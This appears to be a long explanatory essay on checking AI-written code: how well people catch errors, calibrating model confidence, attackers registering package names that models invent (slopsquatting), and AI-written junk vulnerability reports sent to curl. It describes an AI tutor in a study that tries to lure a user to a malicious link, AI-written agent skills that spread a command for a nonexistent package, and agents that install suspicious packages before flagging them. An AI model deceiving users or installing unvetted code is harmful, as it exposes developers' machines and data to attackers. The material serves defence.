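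Splitting a task into parts helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to a person. On questions that require looking up several facts and combining them, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 50% to 8%, or 1 correct answer in 12. Both samples are small. The failures to detect deception are easier to understand. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split the problem into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten correctly and still missed the deception.

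Finally, people can learn from the errors they miss. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before that and 51% afterwards. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks revealed the defect, and they more often recognised it when they saw it. Some of the gain may have come from practice. One participant also said that the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment, but it is harder to keep up through a year of ordinary work.

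### Experts working on their own code

One objection is that the participants in these studies had little reason to care and didn't know the material. Irons and colleagues recruited members of the public, and Xu and colleagues used paid online workers who were not specialists. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks "felt low stakes". By contrast, a maintainer who has worked on a payment system for five years already knows how refunds work, and customers will complain to her if refunds break.

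The objection is probably right about errors that can only be caught by someone who knows the project. It is weaker for errors that take careful reading or specialist knowledge to catch, because professionals missed many of those in the experiments on assertions and security. But those professionals were also working on unfamiliar code, so the studies can't show how much familiarity helps.

Experiments may also make people look better at catching errors than they are. Participants know they are being studied, and they have a short program and time set aside to examine it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a third of the agent's solutions contained a hidden defect. At work, errors may be rarer, and people may have to find them among twenty changed files with little time. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty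 and that users typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output. In 41% of cases, agents had written more than 99% of the committed code.

Records of real work can't provide a detection rate, because they don't include the errors that everyone missed. A team could measure how well its own experts check by planting a few realistic defects in a copy of its code and counting how many the experts find.

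## Can a model's confidence show which outputs to check?

A team's experts can't check every output, but they would find more errors in the same time if each output came with a number showing how likely it was to be right. Language models can supply such numbers in several ways. To be useful, the numbers need both calibration (outputs rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time) and discrimination (right outputs tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones), and they can have one without the other.

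### Calibration and discrimination

If confidence scores are calibrated, 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% are right. Suppose two models each produce 100 outputs, 80 of them right. Model A gives every output a score of 80%. Model B gives 75 outputs a score of 96%, and 72 of those are right. It gives the other 25 a score of 32%, and 8 of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, since 72/75 is 96% and 8/25 is 32%.

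A's scores don't help a developer who has time for 25 checks decide which outputs to check. If she picks 25 at random, she can expect to check 5 of the 20 wrong ones. If she checks the 25 outputs that B marks as doubtful, she checks 17 of the 20. B's scores *discriminate*, meaning that they separate right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a random right output has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for A, the same as for random scores, and 0.875 for B.

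The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort outputs into buckets by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right outputs in each bucket, and average the gaps, giving fuller buckets more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>i</sub>/*N*) |share right<sub>i</sub> − average confidence<sub>i</sub>|,

where bucket *i* holds *n*<sub>i</sub> of the *N* outputs. The ECE is zero for both A and B, so it can't tell them apart. The *Brier score* can. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the confidence and *o* is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and A gets 0.16 and B 0.083.

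Researchers often convert the Brier score into a *skill score*, the proportion by which it improves on the Brier score from giving every output the average accuracy as its confidence. A's skill score is 0 and B's is 0.48. A negative skill score means the model did worse than that baseline. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) notes that the German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

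Scores can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose model C ranks its outputs exactly as B does but gives 99% to the better group and 90% to the worse one. Checking the 25 lowest-scored outputs still covers 17 errors, but a developer who decides to check everything below 80% will check nothing. She also needs accurate scores to decide whether a check is worth the time. By the earlier calculation, if a missed error loses her 250 minutes, a 10-minute check is worthwhile for B's lower-scored outputs but not for the higher-scored ones. If a missed error loses her 500 minutes, she should check all 100 outputs.

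### Why models guess

The wording of an output is a poor substitute for a confidence score, because models often state guesses as plainly as facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only "if you know". It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person with a birthday. So the model will produce some wrong birthdays even if every date in the training text is right.

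Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid ones and errors. The sorter sees equal numbers of each, and accepts a statement if the language model gives it a high enough probability. If the sorter is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the language model's own error rate is at least

2*e* − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is also small after pretraining, so a well-calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

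Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose an average of 0.4 points. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the main ones. They repeated this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

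*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can reward answers that are confident but made up. Models also make up more about concepts that are rare in their training text, and *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that they respond to nonexistent concepts in much the same way as to rare ones. A developer who asks about an obscure library is therefore more likely to get made-up details, and the answer may still sound confident.

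### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates a probability for each. The easiest confidence score to compute is the average, product or lowest of these probabilities, though some companies don't let users see them. The probabilities measure how expected the text is, so buggy code can score high if it looks ordinary. In an example from Spiess and colleagues, the line that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote to complete a function for clearing a list of jobs was wrong, despite an average token probability of 91%. Of the line completions with an average above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

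Another method is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They used the probability of the answer "True" as the score. Larger models gave well-calibrated scores when the researchers put the question in a suitable form. This early result was encouraging, but Spiess and colleagues point out that it came from private models and mostly concerned ordinary language. A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to state a percentage instead.

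She can also ask the same question several times. Three different birthdays are a clear warning. Getting the same birthday each time is weaker evidence that the date is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) applies this to code by generating five more versions of a program. If a token from the original is still there in three of the five, its score is 60%.

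Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on past outputs known to be right or wrong. Gros and Devanbu use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes generated code. That model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the code, so a small model on the developer's own machine can score the output of a large commercial one.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

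A record of right and wrong outputs also makes it possible to repair miscalibrated scores. The most common method, *Platt scaling*, puts each raw score *x* through the curve

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*wx* + *b*)</sup>),

with *w* and *b* chosen to fit the record. For model C, if *x* is the logarithm of the odds, *w* = 1.64 and *b* = −4.36 turn 99% into 96% and 90% into 32%, which are B's scores.

If *w* is positive, the curve keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. If the raw scores carry no information, the best fit gives every output roughly the average accuracy. The result is model A, which has an ECE near zero but doesn't help anyone choose what to check. In the experiments of Spiess and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the corrected scores had a skill of about zero. A low ECE reported without a skill score is therefore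 weak evidence that a confidence score is useful.

### Scores for whole pieces of code

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two other early models on completing lines of code, writing short functions and repairing one-line bugs. Most raw confidence scores had negative skill, and the best had a skill of about 0.05. GPT-3.5's stated confidence in its line completions had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling raised the skill of token probabilities to up to 0.09 for line completion and 0.15 for functions, but rescaling helped little or not at all for repairs.

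The best result for line completion came from showing GPT-3.5 five similar completions, each marked right or wrong, before asking about a new one. With rescaling, this gave a skill of 0.15. Five randomly chosen examples didn't help, so the method needs a record of marked completions large enough to include similar ones.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest why the results on repairs are poor. Most tokens in a repair are obvious, and its correctness depends on a few decisions. If 99 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 30%, the average is still 98%, so the lowest probability is a better way to detect the doubtful token.

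They tested this idea on 14 open-weight models and three kinds of revision. For bug fixes, the lowest token probability gave an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 after Platt scaling. Averages sometimes had an equally low ECE, but only because they gave nearly every fix the same score. The lowest probability produced a much wider range of scores and a better Brier score for every model.

The lowest probability worked less well for changes that human reviewers had requested. A reviewer's comment can often be satisfied in several ways, so a low probability may reflect a choice between good alternatives. Averages ranked these revisions better, and the ECE for the lowest probability was usually 0.14 or more. Lin and colleagues then grouped similar revisions and fitted a separate curve to each group, which lowered the ECE to 0.10 or less for nine of the 14 models.

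That improvement was measured by a lenient standard, which counts a revision as correct if it brings the code any closer to the human version. Only five models did as well when the revision had to match exactly. The reported results also come from the grouping settings that worked best. The researchers estimate that finding those settings requires knowing the outcomes of 20% to 40% of the new examples, or 180 to 360 of the 900 in their test.

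### Which lines to read

A developer reviewing a long function would rather know which lines are doubtful than get one confidence score for the whole function. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write code for 1,775 problems. When a program failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest repair that made it pass. The researchers treated a line as wrong if the repair changed it, then tested how well each method predicted the wrong lines.

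The table gives the study's results for GPT-4o's code after Platt scaling. The last column covers only functions from popular GitHub projects, which are the most realistic tasks in the study. GPT-4o solved 24% of them.

| Source of the score | AUC, all problems | Skill, all problems | Skill, GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
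| Five more samples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Small probe | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The probe looks best over all problems, but for that result it had trained on problems from the same collections. When Gros and Devanbu trained it only on the other collections, its skill fell to 0.08 (last column). The combined results may also overstate how well some methods work, because a predictor can score well just by detecting that a line belongs to a harder collection.

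Comparing samples worked best on the GitHub functions. Gros and Devanbu suggest this is because the models had learned from GitHub code. But the method had a skill of −0.02 before rescaling, so it needed some GitHub functions with known errors to fit the rescaling curve. It also requires five extra generations for every output.

### Confidence about security

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each for the probability that code it had written was secure. The models wrote 36,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks with security risks. A program counted as secure if it passed its functional tests and resisted a test attack.

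Only 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, while 34% were insecure but had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Even if every secure program also had a stated confidence of at least 80%, about 70% of the programs at that level would be insecure. Siddiq and colleagues also give a lower average of 17% for insecure programs with high confidence on the same tasks. With that figure, more than half of the high-confidence programs would still be insecure.

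Part of this overconfidence arose because the prompt told the model to assume that the program passed its functional tests, while the researchers counted every program that failed them as insecure. When they kept only programs that passed, GPT-4o-mini's ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Running the tests before asking about security is therefore an easy way to improve calibration, although this excluded 46% to 86% of the programs, depending on the model.

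One score in the study, the share of 20 programs for the same task that passed the security verification, had an ECE near zero. Because this score is calculated from the test results, it can't help someone decide whether to run the tests.

The models did much worse when they had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects. Of GPT-4o-mini's patches, 16% were secure, and 83% were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. A developer who checked only patches below 80% would therefore have missed almost all the insecure ones. Many of the patches failed to build, which a developer could have found by compiling them. But among those that did build, the ECE was still about 0.5 for all three models.

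Siddiq and colleagues also asked models to repair their own low-scoring programs. At most 2.4% became secure, and two of the models broke about 70% of the programs that had worked. A low score is a better reason to check a program independently than to ask the same model to repair it.

### New tasks and newer models

A correction fitted to one task can fail badly on another. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve to one set of function-writing problems and used it on another such set, average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted it to line completions and used it on functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Assuming that every function had the average chance of being right would have been far more accurate than using the corrected confidence scores.

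A predictor may still help separate correct outputs from errors in a new kind of work, even when its scores are no longer accurate as probabilities. Gros and Devanbu trained a probe only on code and tested it on errors in ordinary text, where it had an AUC of 0.72. Its scores were overconfident, but refitting the calibration curve gave a skill score of 0.07. A team that starts a new kind of project may therefore be able to keep its predictor, but will probably need to collect new examples to correct the scores. Spiess and colleagues found that this correction could require more than 64 examples before it helped at all, and that it kept improving as the number rose into the hundreds.

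None of these code studies tested the strongest current models, and earlier results don't settle what to expect from them. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that larger models and longer pretraining improve calibration, but that extensive training after pretraining often worsens it. A better model also makes fewer mistakes, so a team has to check more outputs to learn whether low confidence scores identify the mistakes. Until someone tests a new model on similar work, its stated 90% confidence needs checking too.

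### Do people use the scores well?

To be useful, a score also has to change what people look at. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI code completions with different highlights. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit helped them work faster and make more targeted edits.

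The first kind of highlight can mark an unusual but correct variable name, while the second marks code the programmer may have to change. However, Spiess and colleagues note that the useful highlights came from edits people had made. A tool that has just generated the code has no such edits, so the experiment shows what a very good predictor could achieve. The probes and repeated samples that Gros and Devanbu tested are attempts to build such a predictor, but they are still far from perfect.

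Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so people infer one from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did.

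When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This is an easy improvement where the internal confidence is reliable. If a model assigns high confidence to nearly every insecure patch, matching the wording to that confidence will only make the patches more persuasive.

Confidence can also direct people's effort without their having to interpret it, as did the bonus described earlier for solving low-confidence pictures unaided.

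### What a threshold can promise

The simplest way to use a score is to set a threshold and check everything below it. With model B and a threshold of 90%, the developer checks 25 outputs instead of 100 and accepts the other 75 unchecked, of which 3, or 4%, are wrong. Her checks may also miss errors. If they catch 75% of the 17 errors below the threshold, she finds about 13, and about 7 of the original 20 get through.

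A confidence threshold is useless if no outputs score above it, even when the scores are well calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with bug fixes by the open-weight model CodeLlama-70B, 40.5% of which exactly matched the human fix. When the scores were based on averaged token probabilities, no fix scored above 44%, so they added little information beyond the model's overall accuracy. Scores based on the least certain tokens, with separate calibration curves for groups of similar tasks, supported thresholds of up to 73%. At each threshold, about that share or more of the fixes scoring above it were exact matches. A developer could use these scores to put the most promising fixes first, but 73% is too low to accept fixes unchecked in a payment system.

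The developer also has to estimate the error rate above her threshold from past outputs. If she has found 3 errors in 75 such outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. She might reasonably skip the checks at 1% but not at 11%. A larger record narrows this range, but only for outputs like those in the record. The error rate can change when she switches to another model, programming language or kind of task, even if the confidence scores stay just as high.

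To notice such a change, she has to keep checking a few randomly chosen outputs from above the threshold. If their error rate has risen from 4% to 20%, a sample of twenty will contain four errors on average instead of about one.

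## What happens when attackers register the package names that models invent?

Checking a sample of outputs can show that a model is making more mistakes, but not that an old mistake has become more dangerous. Suppose a model tells a developer to install a package that doesn't exist. Her command fails and she loses a minute. A month later the model gives her colleague the same advice, but an attacker has since published a package under that name. The colleague's command succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on his machine.

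### Installing by name

Most programs rely on packages, which programmers install by name from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install requests` downloads whatever PyPI holds under the name `requests`, without checking who published it or whether it is the package the developer had in mind.

A package name goes to whoever registers it first. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish a package, and that neither registry reviews first uploads. The package's code can run during installation and has the same access to files and passwords as the person who installed it.

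If nobody has registered an invented package name, pip reports that it can't find the package, so the name is as easy to notice as any other invention in code. Once someone registers it, pip no longer reports that error, and the developer loses the only sign that the model made the name up.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early test of the danger. The researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions, noted which nonexistent packages they suggested repeatedly, and published a harmless package under one of those names. It had 30,000 downloads in three months.

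Registering such names is now called *slopsquatting*. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025. They were discussing how someone could use a registry's log of failed requests to see which missing packages people were trying to install, and therefore which names an attacker would most want.

### How often models invent packages

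In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, collected the names of the packages that the models listed as required, and checked them against lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 distinct names.

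An attacker gains little from a name that a model invents only once. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. So a developer who repeats a prompt to check the answer will often get the same invented name every time.

Most of the names were not misspellings. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and almost half differed by six or more. Another 9% were real JavaScript packages that the models suggested for Python.

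Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open-weight model, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed. The best commercial models had hardly improved, since the lowest rate in 2024 was also 3.6%.

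That comparison is only rough, because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list the packages, while Churilov took the package names from install commands and import statements. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, and if the newer models trained on them, their rates may look too low. GPT-5.4-mini, which Churilov ran with minimal reasoning to save money, gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. More importantly, Churilov tested models answering on their own. A coding agent that searches the web or queries the registry first may invent fewer names, and stronger models have come out since.

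### Correct code that failed the lookup

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 7,955 invented mentions across the five models. The new version reports 6,363, so the earlier total was a quarter too high.

More than half of the difference came from correct code. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, a program that uses `scikit-learn` contains `import sklearn`. The earlier versions looked up import names as if they were package names, and counted 906 correct mentions as inventions. Another 299 referred to packages that existed when the model wrote the code but were missing from an outdated list. Most of the rest were strings that no registry would accept as a package name.

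*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a similar example. The modules in Python's standard library need no installation and have no entry of their own on PyPI. If a researcher forgets to exclude them, the measured average rate of invented Python packages for the eight models in that study rises from 24.7% to 32.3%.

These are false positives of the lookup, and developers can run into them too. When Python reports that a module is missing, a developer may be tempted to run `pip install` with the module's name, which may belong to a different package or to none. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) report in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that an obsolete placeholder called `sklearn` gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want `scikit-learn`. The placeholder is harmless, but its downloads show how easily people can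 install the wrong package by guessing its name.

### Names that every model invents

In the 2024 experiment, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%.

Churilov suggests two causes. Models learn from many of the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which call a package by an informal name. They also overextend naming conventions, producing names that fit the usual pattern whether or not anyone has used them. Because models generally share errors, a second model is a weak check on a package name, and it would not catch any of these 104.

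One registration could therefore reach users of models from four companies. Attackers can't register some of the names. Four npm names begin with a prefix that only its owner, the organisation behind the JavaScript framework Ember, can publish under. PyPI also prohibits certain names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier version of the list, they replied that 41 of its Python names were open to registration.

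### A check that an attacker can change

Looking the name up in the registry before installing the package is an obvious precaution, but it isn't a reliable check. Although the registry doesn't depend on the model, anyone can publish a package there. An attacker can register an invented name in a few minutes and at no cost, and the lookup will then find it. Checking which timeout line 48 of the payment program controls doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can change the answer by uploading something to a public website.

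In November 2026 Churilov checked the 2,282 distinct names that the models had invented in April and found that 25 of them, or 1.1%, now belonged to a package. A lookup would have rejected the other 98.9%.

That detection rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the lookup rejects only names that pip could not have installed anyway. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, it passes the lookup, so checking names before installing them saves a little time but offers no protection against an attacker.

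At least one of the 25 packages had carried malware, which npm had since removed. Two were empty. Churilov did not open the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or companies who register names to stop attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once hosted malware. Some of these may have been ordinary imitations of popular packages, so this doesn't prove that attackers chose the names because models produce them. But the models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware.

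The list of invented names shared by all five models was public by mistake from the end of April until November, which let Churilov check whether publishing such names leads people to register them. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% of each group. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Registration has been rare so far, but a determined attacker could bring the 98.9% figure down sharply. With at most 100 registrations, an attacker could take every name that all five models invent, apart from the four Ember names. A lookup would then pass 40% of the invented mentions, even with the same models and the same lookup. PyPI would block some of those registrations, so the actual share passed would be lower. Still, a team that measures a check's detection rate while attacks are rare learns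 little about how the check will perform once someone profits from its failure.

### The name that spread before anyone registered it

A lookup is more useful to someone about to add a package name to a file that other people will use. An invented name in such a file is harmless at first, but it can stay there for months until somebody registers it.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, written by Eriksen for the company Aikido Security, describes such a case. In October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written *skills*, which are files of instructions for AI agents, to a public code repository. At least two of them told the agent to run `react-codeshift` with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. No package with that name existed, and the name seems to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

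By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, the instruction had reached 237 repositories. Most were direct copies of the original repository, but one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. If the person who first added the skills had looked up the package in the registry, they would have found that it didn't exist yet, and the instruction wouldn't have spread.

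Eriksen published an empty package and tracked its downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, mostly from automated mirrors and security scanners, and then one to four a day. Downloads of unwanted packages normally fall to zero after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the instructions. This is plausible, though download counts don't distinguish agents from people or scripts. Nobody was harmed, and Aikido has kept the name as a placeholder.

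People also write down package names that don't exist. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes how the company registered 128 unclaimed names it had found in documentation and code. The packages drew 121,539 downloads in seven months, 79% of them from three names. Several of the names look like ordinary mix-ups between a tool's command and its package, such as `depcruise`, which is a command in the package `dependency-cruiser`. One of the 128 names had almost 4,000 downloads in a week, so the invented `react-codeshift` was a small addition to an older problem.

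Before `npx` downloads a package, it prompts the user to confirm. The prompt shows the package's name and version but not who published it or when. Eriksen admits that, like everyone else, he answers yes out of habit.

### When an agent installs without asking

If a coding agent's settings let it run commands without approval, it can choose a package, install it and run its code before the developer has seen the name.

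Bagmar and Saraf tested how often agents notice a wrong package name before installing it. They had nine agents, each a different combination of a model and a *harness* (the software that carries out the model's commands), set up small projects whose documentation contained planted errors. In 1,080 of the runs, the error was an altered package name. The agents avoided or reported it before installing anything in 989 of these runs. In the other 91, they ran the installation, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem afterwards.

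In those 68 runs, the agent knew enough to doubt the name, but did so only after malicious code would already have run. The same happened with outdated packages. No agent refused a version with a known security flaw in any of 270 runs. But when Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused one such package in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction.

The harness could matter as much as the model. On one project, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed an untrusted source for a package in all 10 runs with Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the untrusted source every time in Claude Code and caught it every time in Copilot. So a team can't assume its agent is careful just because the same model did well in a different harness.

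Agents also fetch public code repositories. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the command to copy a repository, giving the project's name but not its owner. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories created in 2025, and 0.9% of the time for five well-known repositories from 2013 to 2018. The newer projects were mostly missing from the models' training data, and a model can't work out an owner's name from a pattern.

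In runs with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched the web first and 0.9% when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Spira and colleagues also asked an AI assistant to install 14 skills, ten times each, and in 127 of the 140 attempts it settled on a name that nobody had registered. They had chosen skills with names that were easy to get wrong, so the rate for skills in general is probably lower. A user can avoid much of the risk by giving the agent the full address.

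Search seems to help less with packages. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that, on web development tasks, coding agents with search invented about half as many package names as the models did. An agent that could check each package against live sources did best, but it still let a few invented names through. The test was small because the company ran the agents by hand on only the ten tasks that had caused the most trouble.

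### What to check instead

A package's existence is poor evidence that it is the one the developer wants. If a model suggests a package for communicating with a payment service, she should take the name from the service's own documentation rather than from the model. She shouldn't rely on the package's page either, because the publisher writes that page and can claim a connection with anyone. The model's output is still a useful lead, since it suggests that a ready-made package may exist.

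Official documentation can be wrong too. Eriksen began looking for unregistered names after the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, led to a package that didn't exist. Checking who published a package, what else they have published, and when the package first appeared can therefore help. Churilov found 25 invented names registered, all for packages less than six months old at the time of the check, so a rule against packages that new would have blocked them all. Such a rule also blocks good new packages, and an attacker can get past it by waiting, though the delay gives others time to find the malware.

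Download counts are a worse guide. Mirrors and scanners download packages that nobody uses, and `sklearn` has millions of downloads even though it isn't the package people want.

A team can also keep a list of approved packages and let agents install only those. Publishing a package under an invented name doesn't add it to the list, so agents can't install it. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list based on popularity more effective than a plain lookup, but they call it blunt and note that somebody has to keep it up to date. The extra work is mostly for new packages, which a person has to examine once before anyone can use them.

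Checking every suggestion by hand would be hard to justify. Based on Churilov's figures, roughly one package mention in 2,000 is an invented name that someone has since registered, assuming registered names come up about as often as other invented ones. At five minutes a check, a developer would spend about 167 hours to find one, and it might be harmless. It makes more sense for software to check every package against the approved list and an age limit, and for people to look at the few that fail.

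The software has to act before installation, regardless of what the model decides. Some harnesses allow this through *hooks*, programs that run at fixed points in the agent's work and can block a command. Bagmar and Saraf found that a hook checking names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gaps left by instructions to the model.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a hook that blocks nonexistent packages and outdated versions. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, the models ended up with the latest version in more than 90% of those cases. In one test, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and the hook blocked the package.

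DeepSeek sometimes rejected the hook's corrections because they mentioned versions newer than its training data. In one run, its output denied that a real version existed and suggested that somebody had planted the message. An attacker can't change a model's memory by registering a name, but that memory is out of date, so it also makes real packages and versions look suspect.

The hook checks the registry to see whether a package exists, so an invented name passes as soon as someone registers it. The hook also requires the latest version, which conflicts with the common practice of waiting a few days before installing a new release in case it turns out to be malicious. The conflict is smaller for invented names, because a team can require an old package with a recent version, such as one that has existed for eight years and was updated yesterday. This doesn't protect against an attacker who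 takes over an established package.

A real package can also be a bad choice. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 changes to the packages that projects use and found that coding agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time. Bagmar and Saraf, citing the same study, put the rate for people at 1.64%.

If an agent has to install a package that nobody has checked, it can use a disposable environment with no passwords and little network access. TrendAI recommends this for all installations that an AI suggests. The package may still be malicious, but it has less to steal, and the developer can delete the environment afterward.

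Model developers can reduce the number of invented names, though this has had drawbacks. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. The share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model also solved fewer programming problems, down from 51.4% to 25.3%. Giving models relevant information about real packages along with the question required no retraining, and in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* it reduced the average rate of invented packages for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%.

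Defenders can register invented names as easily as attackers can. Eriksen registered some before anyone hostile took them, and maintainers can do the same with likely misspellings of their own packages. npm already refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, but this misses most invented names because they don't closely resemble any existing package's. Registries could also block the names that models invent most often, using the logs of failed requests that Nesbitt and Larson discussed to decide which to block first.

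## What happens when AI bug reports outnumber the people who check them?

A hook can screen package names automatically, but a report claiming a security flaw usually goes to a maintainer, who has to read it, try to reproduce the failure and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. Many open-source projects have only one maintainer, often unpaid.

The curl project is a good case to follow because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures as they changed. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers.

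### The rise and fall of junk reports

From 2019, curl paid bounties of $500 to $10,000 for reports of real vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. In a talk described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be real, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. The share for all of 2025 was below 5%.

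One report from May 2025 described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web traffic protocol, and included a demonstration program and debugger output. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

Maintainers used to be able to use writing quality as a quick first filter for bug reports. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), good writing often went with careful analysis and reproducible findings. Now anyone can use a model to produce a well-written report without doing the analysis.

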